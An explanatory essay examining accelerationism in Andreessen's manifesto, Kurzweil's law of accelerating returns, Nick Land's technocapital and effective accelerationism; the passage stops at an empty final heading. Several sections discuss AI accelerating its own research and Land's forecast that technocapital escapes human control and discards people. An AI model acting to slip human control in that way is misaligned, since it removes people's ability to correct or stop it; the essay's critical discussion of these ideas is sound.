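# Accelerationism in Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

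## What the passage says and how its argument works

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Its aim is economic growth without end. The word predates the essay. For the British philosopher Nick Land, whom Andreessen credits, capitalism and technology formed a self-driving process that humans neither control nor survive unchanged, whereas Andreessen's version is a programme for making people richer.

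Andreessen helped write Mosaic, an early web browser, and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a firm that invests in technology start-ups. He posted the manifesto on the firm's website and on his own Substack newsletter on 16 October 2023. VentureBeat's news report called the post "defiant and provocative". The firm was still promoting it on 1 January 2026, when it re-posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation about the essay between the firm's two founders.

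The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki counts about 5,200 words and roughly 108 statements in the essay, which has 15 parts. Many of the statements open with "We believe", so the essay reads more like a creed than a paper. Andreessen ends with a list of 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", which he offers "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations", and tells the reader to read their work. The list includes the economists Adam Smith, Friedrich Hayek and Paul Romer, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Land, two pseudonymous founders of the online movement effective accelerationism, and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. Andreessen doesn't cite where Land wrote of a "techno-capital machine" or give Kurzweil's evidence for his law.

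### The techno-capital machine

Andreessen defines accelerationism in a short section of the essay headed "The Techno-Capital Machine". He begins by saying that technology and markets combine to form what Land "has termed the techno-capital machine". Andreessen describes it as "the engine of perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance".

Andreessen writes that this machine "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward". In his account, comparative advantage (the principle that each party gains by concentrating on whatever it gives up least to make) increases specialization and trade. This lowers prices, which leaves buyers with money to spend on other things. Because human wants are "endless", entrepreneurs can always find something new to sell, and they deploy "unlimited numbers of people and machines" to make it. He implies but does not state the last step, in which the new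 products and methods lower prices again and the process repeats.

As evidence, Andreessen writes that the spiral has been running "for hundreds of years" and that in 2019, before the pandemic, the world had more jobs, higher wages and higher living standards than ever before. This is evidence of growth, but not evidence that growth is speeding up or will last, since anything that grows, even ever more slowly, sets a new record every year.

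Andreessen next compares the machine to evolution. He says it "makes natural selection work for us in the realm of ideas", because the most productive ideas win, combine and generate better ones. He then invokes Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that advances in technology "tend to feed on themselves" and so make later advances come faster. Directly after this, he declares a belief in accelerationism and gives it two purposes: "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", and to ensure that the upward spiral "continues forever".

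Andreessen closes the part by assuring readers that the machine is "not anti-human" and that, like all machines, it "works for us". Its "cornerstone resources" are intelligence and energy, which he later proposes to join in a feedback loop and drive "to infinity".

Together with the parts on technology and markets that come before it, the passage yields an argument of this shape:

1. Technology is the only perpetual source of growth.
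2. Markets and technology reinforce each other.
3. Technological advances speed up further advances.
4. The resulting growth benefits everyone.
5. So people should deliberately push technology forward.

Andreessen reaches his opening premise by elimination. He argues that growth can come from population, natural resources or technology, and that technology is what remains because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom the manifesto lists among its patron saints, gives different sources of growth in his Nobel lecture, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026): capital accumulation, gains from trade and specialization, better institutions, and technological progress. Mokyr argues that the first three all run into diminishing returns, which again leaves technology.

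So the premise still stands, with better support than Andreessen gives it. But Mokyr's list poses a problem for the spiral, which starts with more specialization and trade, a source of growth that weakens over time. The argument by elimination also shows only that if growth continues forever, technology must drive it. Andreessen relies on Kurzweil to argue that technology can do so.

### Kurzweil's law

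Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that in both, each stage produces more capable methods that are used to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. He estimated that this rate was doubling about every decade, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

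He supports the idea with a small model of computing. Let V be the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed, because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's:

dW/dt = c₂V

Combining the two equations gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), which appears in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, and computing speed grows with it.

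Kurzweil then adds another feedback loop. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on it, so the resources for the next round of development also grow exponentially, and the growth rate itself rises. He saw this pattern in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing.

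Ray Kurzweil grants that any single method follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling off. He expected transistors, for example, to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest. But he argues that a new method takes over as the old one flattens, and that the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. By his count, this change of method had already happened at least four times in computing.

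The argument depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge grows in strict proportion to existing knowledge. An example with invented numbers compares this with a case where each idea is somewhat harder to find than the last. Knowledge, W, starts at 1 in both cases. It grows at dW/dt = 0.1W under Kurzweil's rule and at dW/dt = 0.1√W with diminishing returns.

| Years | Kurzweil's rule: W = e^(0.1t) | Diminishing returns: W = (1 + 0.05t)² |
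|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 12.2 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 148 | 12.25 |
| 100 | about 22,000 | 36 |

In both columns, advances feed on themselves and knowledge grows by a larger amount each year, so Andreessen's one-sentence version of the law is true of either. The columns differ in the percentage rate of growth, which stays at 10 per cent a year for ever under Kurzweil's rule but, with diminishing returns, drops below 3 per cent after 50 years and keeps falling towards zero. The dispute is over which column describes real research.

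### Why an endless spiral needs a push

On Kurzweil's own account, accelerationists have little need to "ensure" that his law is fulfilled. He writes that the main force behind technology is "economic imperative". Each small improvement sells, and companies that fall behind go out of business. To stop this, people "would have to repeal capitalism". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) presents his law as a claim that the Singularity, Kurzweil's name for change so rapid that it ruptures human history, is "not just likely but inevitable".

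Andreessen could reply that he says only that advances "tend to" feed on themselves, and that bad policy can block a tendency. Near the end of the manifesto, he quotes the physicist David Deutsch as saying that "the future is open, not predetermined". He also gives the example of nuclear power. President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000, but the country never built them because, Andreessen says, bad ideas "effectively outlawed fission".

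The New Atlantis' *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere* likewise takes him to mean that the spiral is "not guaranteed" and so needs acceleration. The Oxford scholar Carl Benedikt Frey offers some independent support for this in Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, arguing that technological progress can reverse when entrenched institutions block new ideas.

The reply makes the passage consistent but weakens its claim. If policy can block the spiral, Andreessen cannot say that it "never ends", only that it need not end. Even this goes further than Kurzweil, who expects the capacity of matter and energy to support intelligence to become an issue "within a couple of centuries".

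The reply also changes what the argument supports. If obstruction is the only danger, there is reason to remove particular rules and institutions, but not yet to push technology forward. Pushing makes sense only if technology would slow down even with nothing in its way. There is good evidence that it would, but that evidence counts against Kurzweil's law.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split economic growth into two factors, the number of researchers and the growth each researcher yields, which they call research productivity. Many models of growth, including a classic one by Romer, hold research productivity constant. In these models, a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a fixed percentage for ever. This is close to an economic version of Kurzweil's assumption about knowledge.

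The data do not fit it. Since the 1930s, research effort in the United States has risen by a factor of 23, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Annual productivity growth ended the period at a little over half its starting rate, and it would have dropped much further if the country had not kept adding researchers. The same pattern appears in computer chips, a central example for Kurzweil. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing exponentially, doubling about every two years, but by 2017 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

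The illustration above shows how both facts can hold. In the case with diminishing returns, knowledge would still grow at a steady 10 per cent a year if the number of researchers rose in step with √W, an increase in researchers of about twelvefold over 50 years. A plot of knowledge would then show Kurzweil's exponential curve, but the curve would come from hiring more researchers, not from ideas generating more ideas.

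Kurzweil could answer that progress in any single technology always levels off and that new technologies replace old ones. Bloom and colleagues considered that possibility. If entirely new product lines kept research as fruitful as before, research productivity would hold up across the whole economy, but they found that it fell 41-fold.

Another objection, raised in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, is to measuring ideas by the percentage they add to productivity, as Bloom and colleagues do. The objection is reasonable, since absolute gains can keep growing while the percentage falls. But percentages are the right measure for testing Kurzweil's law, because the law is a claim about exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

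*Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that ideas do get harder to find, but that this alone does not end growth, because research effort can rise to compensate. In *The great productivity stagnation*, Warsh quotes the economists' estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep growth constant.

This gives Andreessen a better, though less optimistic, reason for deliberately accelerating technology than Kurzweil's law does. Somebody has to keep finding and paying for the extra researchers. With populations shrinking, as Andreessen himself describes, the supply of people must eventually run out unless machines can do the research.

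By late 2026 machines were doing some of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether advances in AI speed up further advances. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

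Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative judgment that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

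The estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considers it plausible that the true speed-up is closer to 1.3-fold, or to threefold. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

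If METR is right, Kurzweil's feedback loop is running fast in one industry. But a year of data from one company is too little to tell a lasting exponential from the steep middle of an S-curve. Faster progress in building AI models is also not the same as faster economic growth, and the upward spiral is a claim about the economy.

### Do markets and technology reinforce each other?

The AI industry is also a good current example of markets and technology reinforcing each other. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annualized 8 times in 2026 up to the time of writing. Companies can spend the added revenue on computing power to build better models, which bring in more revenue.

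Prewitt (2025), in *The Progress Paradox*, an essay for the magazine Noema, rejects the general rule and argues that when either markets or technology develops, the other tends to stagnate. The economic reasoning is that competition pushes prices down towards costs and imitators soon copy whatever works, so a firm in a fully competitive market has little to gain by paying for research. Prewitt points out that markets have always needed some protection for inventors, such as intellectual property law, and that start-ups innovate in the hope of joining "the happy ranks of the monopolists". Prewitt adds that many celebrated American economists taught much the same in the middle of the twentieth century.

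Some of Andreessen's material supports the objection. He cites the economist William Nordhaus for the finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value, and concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". Yet he also writes that profits are the incentive for producing anything. If so, the 2 per cent measures how weak that incentive is, and the falling prices that drive the spiral also reduce the inventor's return. Joseph Schumpeter, whom Andreessen also lists among his patron saints, argued that some degree of monopoly helps to pay for innovation.

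The AI boom can be read as evidence for or against Prewitt. Todd describes fierce competition from open-source models, which holds prices down, yet investment has surged, and this seems to count against Prewitt. But investors may be investing because they expect a few companies to dominate eventually, in which case the boom is what Prewitt would predict. It seems safe to say that markets and technology reinforce each other where inventors have some shelter from competition. Andreessen's claim is stronger, since he counts monopolies among his enemies and credits markets with preventing them.

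### Who gains

Andreessen argues only briefly that growth benefits everyone. He says falling prices help all those who buy things, "which is to say everyone". But most people also sell their work, and a worker whose pay falls faster than prices ends up poorer. Elsewhere he argues that technology raises wages by raising what each worker can produce, and that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage implies that people will have something worth trading even if machines do everything better, but not that the trade will pay enough to live on.

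The assurance that the machine "works for us" has even less support, and Kurzweil's view does not provide any. Kurzweil expects progress to become so fast that it "will literally get out of our control", and expects nonbiological intelligence to dominate eventually. This does not trouble him, because he counts such intelligence as part of human civilization and thinks that people will merge with it. Andreessen keeps the acceleration but rejects the loss of control, writing that people "are, have been, and will always be the masters of technology". He gives no argument for the "always", though his conclusion depends on it, because a good reason to speed up a machine that serves people is not a reason to speed up one that might stop serving them.

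## Nick Land's technocapital and what Andreessen changed

Andreessen credits the philosopher Nick Land with the idea of the techno-capital machine, but Land did not think the machine served people. He called mankind "its temporary host, not its master". Andreessen kept Land's picture of technology and markets driving each other but drew the opposite conclusion from it, without telling readers so.

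### Land's career

Land, born in Britain in 1962, taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. In 1995 he and another Warwick philosopher, Sadie Plant, founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a collective that mixed French philosophy with cyberpunk fiction, rave culture and the occult. The critic Mark Fisher and the musician Kode9 were both involved in it. Vincent Lê, who has written a book on Land, calls the group's thinking "sleepless and drug-fuelled" in *The no-human future* (2026), an essay for the magazine Aeon. Land resigned from Warwick in the late 1990s, had a breakdown and later settled in Shanghai.

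There he moved to the far right. His online essay "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012) attacked democracy and equality. e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* names Land and the American blogger Curtis Yarvin as the "primary representatives" of the neoreactionary movement. In 2017 the New Centre for Research & Practice, where Land taught, cut ties with him over what it called "intolerant opinions about Muslims and immigrants", according to the encyclopedia article *Nick Land*.

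According to Lê, Land had the same aim in both halves of his career, which was to stop people treating human beings as the centre of reality. Around 1988 he expected a revolt against capitalism to do this. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better, because it was likely to produce machines whose intelligence would expose the limits of our own. So "anti-human" describes Land's aim for philosophy as well as his gloomy forecast. He wanted philosophy to stop judging everything by its value to people, whereas Andreessen judges the techno-capital machine by that value.

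### Technocapital

Technocapital is Nick Land's word for technology and capital fused into one self-reinforcing process. In the first sentence of his essay "Meltdown" (1994), quoted in Brown Pundits' commentary *Meltdown Bhāṣya* (2025), Land writes that "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". He says this capture began in the Renaissance, when rational calculation and ocean trade started turning more and more of the world into goods for sale. Two sentences later, Land writes that markets are learning to "manufacture intelligence" while politics "tries to get a grip".

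Epoch Magazine describes this singularity as the stage where markets, machines and intelligence have merged so closely that capitalism appears to run and escalate by itself. Kurzweil's Singularity is also a break in human history, but he expects people to merge with their machines and survive. Land, by contrast, wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", a line d'Ancona uses to open the profile *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

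"Meltdown" reads more like science fiction than argument. Land set out his reasoning more plainly in "A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism" (2017), which the blog Obsolete Capitalism reproduces in full. He starts from the distinction between negative and positive feedback in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to bring a room back to a target temperature when it drifts away. Positive feedback has no target, and each change causes more change in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

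Land argues that capitalism runs on positive feedback, with commerce and industry that "mutually excite each other in a runaway process". This process pulls settled arrangements loose, an effect he calls "deterritorialization", a term from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Because the process has no aim outside itself, he concludes that it "grows in order to grow."

That conclusion does not by itself mean that people cannot control the machine. Compound interest is also positive feedback with no target, but the saver still owns the money. A process with no purpose of its own can still be useful to someone, who may also be able to stop it.

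Land's case that nobody can stop acceleration rests on a separate argument about time. Thinking takes time, and an accelerating process leaves less and less of it. People fail to notice, he argues, because they treat the time available for decisions as "an historical constant, rather than a variable". So institutions keep deliberating at their old pace while "events increasingly just happen", and public debate about acceleration starts "just in time to be too late" to stop it.

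For example, suppose a legislature needs four years to pass a law on some technology. If the technology doubles in power every eight years, it will be about 1.4 times as powerful when the law takes effect as when drafting began. If it doubles every year, it will be 16 times as powerful, and the law may no longer fit it.

But the argument needs the whole process to be speeding up, and the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured is evidence that much of the economy is not. It also assumes that rules must change as fast as the things they govern. Many rules don't need to; a speed limit of 50 does not need rewriting each time a manufacturer builds a faster car. Politics can also stop a technology for decades, as in Andreessen's own example of nuclear power, which he says bad ideas "effectively outlawed". Land allows for "retardations" and "inhibitions" but gives them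 no weight in the long run. If a fifty-year delay counts as a retardation, it is hard to say what evidence could count against his view.

### The other meanings of the word

A critic later gave Land's 1990s theory the label "accelerationism", and other people then adopted the label for their own causes. People who use it today differ in what they want to speed up and what they expect to result.

| Who uses it | What speeds up | Expected result |
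|---|---|---|
| Land | Capitalism and technology, as one process that drives itself | An intelligence with no further need of humans |
| Left accelerationists | Technology, freed from capitalism | A society beyond capitalism |
| Neo-Nazi militants | Racial and social conflict | Collapse, then a white ethnostate |
| Andreessen | Technological development, through markets | Endless growth that benefits everyone |

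The critic, the British theorist Benjamin Noys, was targeting a group of French thinkers who, after the failed uprisings of 1968, looked for a way out of capitalism by going further into it. In words that Lê quotes, Noys summed up their attitude as a desire "to radicalise capitalism itself: the worse the better". Deleuze and Guattari had asked in 1972 whether the revolutionary path might be to "accelerate the process" of the market instead of withdrawing from it. Marx had said something similar in 1848, when he said he favoured free trade because it was destructive and would hasten the revolution.

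Accounts date the coinage of "accelerationism" to either 2008 or 2010. *A Marxist heresy?*, an article in the journal Radical Philosophy, places the first use in Noys's 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*. The word must be a little older than the book, because Eurozine's *Benjamin Noys* lists the book as forthcoming in September 2010, and the blog Marginal Utility (2010) credited Noys with "a useful term" in June. The word caught on in online arguments after the financial crash of 2008, when, as Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) recounts, the old question of what could count as "the new" became more urgent.

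Roger Zelazny had used the word earlier, in his 1967 novel *Lord of Light*, for a plan to share the gods' advanced technology with ordinary people. That is close to what Andreessen means by it, and much closer than anything in Noys or Land.

In 2013 Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek adopted the insult as the name of a left-wing programme. Their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" proposed using the technology and infrastructure that capitalism had built to move beyond capitalism. Land replied that the plan depended on "a wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration. He argued that anything that reliably speeds society up is capital by its nature. That makes his claim true by definition, because if a socialist state doubled the pace of invention, Land could call that state capital. Andreessen sides with Land here, since he also treats technology and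 markets as a single machine, though he at least offers economic reasons for joining them.

Security agencies track accelerationism in its violent sense. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 posted a manifesto with a section on "Destabilisation and Accelerationism", calling for destabilizing society wherever possible. In 2024 Australia's domestic intelligence chief listed "accelerationists" among the country's terrorist threats and described them as white supremacists who want the present order to fall. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, observes that hardly anyone now claims the label except violent actors on the far right and, in the corporate world, the effective accelerationists.

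It is a mistake to read this sense into Andreessen's passage, because he says he wants to propel technological development. His upward spiral begins with specialization and trade, which depend on people being able to rely on strangers, so a social collapse would halt it at the start. Even the milder slogan that Noys attacked, "the worse the better", does not fit, because Andreessen expects life to improve throughout. His politics may be open to other objections, but his use of the word "accelerationism" is not evidence for them.

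### What Andreessen kept and what he reversed

Andreessen and Land share a vocabulary, and both describe a loop in which technology and markets feed each other. Both also regard attempts to restrain that loop as the problem. They disagree about who benefits from the loop, whether people can direct it, and what eventually happens to people.

Andreessen's claim that the machine "works for us" rests on a reason he doesn't state. In his spiral, growth depends on human buyers, so the machine has to keep satisfying human wants. This argument is better than the manifesto's bare assurance, and it has been roughly right for most of the history of capitalism.

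With the word "temporary", Land identifies the weak point in it, since a host matters only while the guest cannot live elsewhere. Companies already buy most of their machinery, software and materials from other companies. Today that trade ultimately serves people who want things like meals and phones, but if machines could design, build and finance other machines, it might continue without any human customers. Land assumes this will happen, while Andreessen assumes it won't. Much depends on who would own the machines and whether the owners could still switch them off, which neither man discusses in any detail.

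Andreessen's definition requires somebody to do the "conscious and deliberate" pushing, whereas Land thinks the process accelerates by itself and people are too slow to take charge of it. Land repeated the point in an October 2025 interview with Sobchak for The Spectator, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*: "You can't command the process, but you can move with it." He told Sobchak that the only agency left to people is to cooperate with what is happening instead of resisting it.

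Land and Andreessen support similar policies. Sobchak describes the CCRU's accelerationism as a call for deregulation and smaller government, and Andreessen wants much the same. Their disagreement would matter in practice only if technocapital began to do harm. Andreessen thinks people could then correct it because they are its masters, while Land's view implies that they would already have given up their last chance to do so, or never had one.

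Neither Andreessen nor Land sets a limit to growth. Andreessen expects humanity's descendants to live among the stars, while Land expects the process to continue without us. Land's forecast has not come true in the 32 years since "Meltdown", though his phrase "near-future" gives no date. He told Sobchak that even cautious people now talk of artificial general intelligence around 2027.

Land also rejects the idea that speed means improvement. "The acceleration isn't progress", he said in the interview. "It's a kind of entropy with speed attached." Sobchak had asked him about Donald Trump, social media and AI-generated content, so he was commenting on public life, not revising his theory of capital. Still, Andreessen would be unlikely to say the same, because the manifesto treats a faster machine as better for everybody.

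### Misreading or deliberate reversal?

Within two weeks of the manifesto's publication, the journalist Max Read wrote that Andreessen "gets Land exactly backwards". *Reading, Watching 10.29.23* (Ganz, 2023) recommended Read's newsletter article by 29 October, and *Following up on yesterday's post* (Observational Epidemiology, 2023) quotes it at length. Read writes that in Land's theory techno-capital "is our boss, not the other way around". He describes it as something like an alien intelligence from the far future that uses people for its own development and will discard them once it no longer needs them.

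Read is right about who is in charge, and Land's texts support even the stranger part of the description. Land's essay "Machinic Desire" presents the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from its enemy's resources. "Exactly" is slightly too strong, since Andreessen does keep the feedback loop.

Read also complains that Land's term is "techno-capital", not "the techno-capital machine", and asks whether Andreessen has read the work he cites. The wording is weak evidence that he hasn't. "Meltdown" uses "technocapital singularity" and, in the next sentence, "machine runaway", so Andreessen may have combined the two into "techno-capital machine". The 2017 essay contains neither "technocapital" nor the longer phrase, but Lê, who knows Land's work well, also writes "techno-capital machine" when explaining it. Read himself misquotes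 Land's most famous line as "Nothing human survives the near future".

The way the manifesto introduces technocapital is a stronger reason to suspect a misreading. Andreessen credits the term to Land and then immediately praises the machine, so anyone new to Land would assume Land praised it too. A writer who knew he was contradicting his source would normally say so.

Yet a few lines later Andreessen insists that the machine is "not anti-human" and "may be the most pro-human thing there is", though nobody in the passage has suggested otherwise. The denial makes most sense as an answer to Land, whose theory is deliberately anti-human, and it suggests that Andreessen knew at least the reputation of the idea he was borrowing. This evidence is not conclusive, because people who have never heard of Land also call technology inhuman, and Andreessen had many such critics in mind when he wrote.

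Later evidence shows an interest in Land's ideas, but it doesn't show what Andreessen understood of them in October 2023. In August 2025, his firm posted *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), a conversation for the podcast Hermitix. *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), an episode subtitled "Who Is Nick Land?", followed two months later. The firm advertised it as being partly about "Silicon Valley's favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher".

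Andreessen seems more likely to have reversed Land's idea knowingly than to have misread it. BLIIS's *Nick Land, Accelerationism, and Techno-Occultism* describes what Silicon Valley has taken up as "a domesticated and sanitized Landism", which fits the manifesto well. Reversing a philosopher's idea is legitimate, but when Marx did it with Hegel, he said so and argued for the change. Andreessen offers a denial instead of an argument. Citing Land doesn't support his claim that the machine serves people, so that claim depends on the economics alone.

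Andreessen may also have picked up the idea after the effective accelerationists had already reversed it. They had been borrowing from Land since 2022, and two of their founders are on the manifesto's list of patron saints. Noys writes that they turned a dystopian picture of corporations as living, thinking beings into "the promise of a radical new future".

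## Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's later position

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that favours the fastest possible technological progress, above all in AI. Andreessen had added "e/acc" to his Twitter profile by July 2023, about three months before he published the manifesto. He and the movement's founders want similar policies for different reasons. The founders argue from thermodynamics and want intelligence to spread whether or not it is human, while Andreessen argues from economics and promises benefits to people.

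### Origins

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced effective accelerationism, a movement he launched with three other pseudonymous users, including one called bayeslord. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

In *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova traces e/acc to late-night Twitter voice chats early in the Covid pandemic. Many participants worked for large technology companies, which they found timid. Jezos recalled thinking, "Let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". He also admitted the launch announcement was partly a joke.

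In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then he was running Extropic, which Fortune (2023) described as a "stealth AI hardware startup".

Asparouhova calls e/acc a "cultural mirror" without a fixed agenda, and many people seem to have adopted the label because they liked its mood. But its founders also had a theory, which they set out in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022.

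### The argument from physics

The theory begins with dissipative adaptation, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. When an outside energy source keeps driving matter, as sunlight drives the surface of the Earth, the matter may settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing the energy and releasing it as heat. The e/acc founders conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).

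Effective accelerationists describe life as matter that has become good at capturing energy, and say it replicates because more copies capture more. In their view, intelligence helps organisms find resources more quickly than evolution alone could. They call companies and states "meta-organisms" made of many people, and say markets send resources to the ones most useful to civilization. They therefore consider capitalism "a form of intelligence", an idea they credit to Land. They want to speed up this process towards its limit, which they call the "technocapital singularity", a phrase they take from Land.

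Effective accelerationists base their case against regulation on biology. According to Ronald Fisher's theorem of natural selection, the average fitness of a population rises faster when fitness varies more. In an economy split equally between firms growing at 2 per cent a year and firms growing at 8 per cent, average growth is 5 per cent in the first year and about 5.09 per cent in the second, because the faster firms now make up more of the economy. If every firm grew at 5 per cent, the average would not change.

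Variety helps selection, and the founders object that regulators reduce it. But "fitness" here means only growth, and a firm can grow by polluting a river or lobbying against its rivals. Regulation also does not always reduce variety, since breaking up a monopoly may increase it.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, checks the physics against England's work. England built on a 1999 result by G. E. Crooks, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

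P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process releases into its surroundings, and k is a very small constant. In the essay's example, a 170-gram billiard ball moving at 5 metres a second releases about 2 joules of heat as friction stops it. The table's cloth could in principle return that heat and set the ball rolling back, but the formula puts the odds at about one in e^(5×10²⁰), so nobody will ever see it happen.

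To compare two possible outcomes of the same starting point, A and B, one can apply the formula to each and divide. In simplified form:

P(A) / P(B) = [P(A reversed) / P(B reversed)] × e^((ΔS_A − ΔS_B)/k)

The e/acc argument relies on the last factor, which exponentially favours the outcome that releases more entropy. But the factor in square brackets can outweigh it, because a high barrier makes an outcome hard to reach as well as hard to undo. Suppose A's extra entropy multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but A is e¹⁵ times less likely than B to run backwards. Then A is about 150 times less likely to occur than B.

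A mathematics student who replied to the essay points out that nobody can feasibly estimate the bracketed factor for a complicated system. The student also quotes England's own 2015 warning that "we cannot generally assume that dissipation rates must always increase over time".

The theory also requires an outside source of energy and surroundings that absorb heat. As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole has neither. According to the essay, black holes also produce so much entropy that life's contribution is tiny on the largest scales. A civilization that used all the energy of the Milky Way but stopped two small black holes from merging would prevent more entropy than it could produce in billions of years. England's work may help explain how some lifelike structures form, but it doesn't show that the universe favours larger and smarter civilizations.

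### From what happens to what should happen

Even if the universe did favour such civilizations, it would not follow that people should help. The founders say that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". A reader commenting on the founders' notes imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the biology, but that is no reason to let her die.

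*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) states the general rule that premises containing no values cannot validly lead to a conclusion that contains them. For example, the fact that few people are honest does not imply that dishonesty is ethical. Similarly, "the universe tends towards X" implies nothing about what people should do without a second premise, such as "people should promote whatever the universe tends towards". That premise is hard to accept, since the universe also tends towards the death of everyone in it.

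Some writers reject the rule against deriving values from facts. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which defends an ethics based on thermodynamics, argues that the issue is "how to commit the naturalistic fallacy, not whether we can avoid it". Perhaps people always draw their values from facts of some kind, but they would still need a reason to choose entropy over, say, the fact that people suffer. The same work concedes that during a crisis it is hard to tell whether destruction is leading to something better, so thermodynamics is a poor guide when people most need one.

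A more persuasive defence of acceleration is that survival requires it. According to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), growth in complexity is a physical imperative, and "systems that cease to adapt are inevitably erased". This gives anyone who wants to survive a reason to adapt. But adapting is different from growing as fast as possible, since a fast-growing tumour can kill the host it depends on. The argument also supports acceleration only if the people who accelerate are likely to survive it.

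The argument has the same difficulty as Kurzweil's law. If physics overwhelmingly favours growth, growth doesn't need a movement to support it, and if regulators can stop growth, physics doesn't favour it as strongly as the phrase "will of the universe" suggests.

The founders would do better to say that people should spread intelligence and consciousness because both are good. They come close when they describe what follows "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". That is an ordinary moral claim, which others can accept or dispute, and the physics matters only to how easily people could act on it.

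### Must intelligence stay human?

The founders write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They contrast this with transhumanism, which they take to mean improving human beings, starting from the human form. They call an exclusive focus on that goal "awfully anthropocentric" and expect later generations to view it the way people now view the belief that the Sun orbits the Earth. They argue that consciousness will have to move to non-biological hardware to reach the stars, and that working on this directly is among the best ways to help civilization grow.

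Jezos and bayeslord attribute the "post-humanist" view only to "parts of e/acc", including Jezos himself, and it is not a wish for human extinction. They have also said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. But what they value could survive without people. They dismiss the worry that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings because they think such machines would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They give no evidence for this important claim.

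### How close is the manifesto to e/acc?

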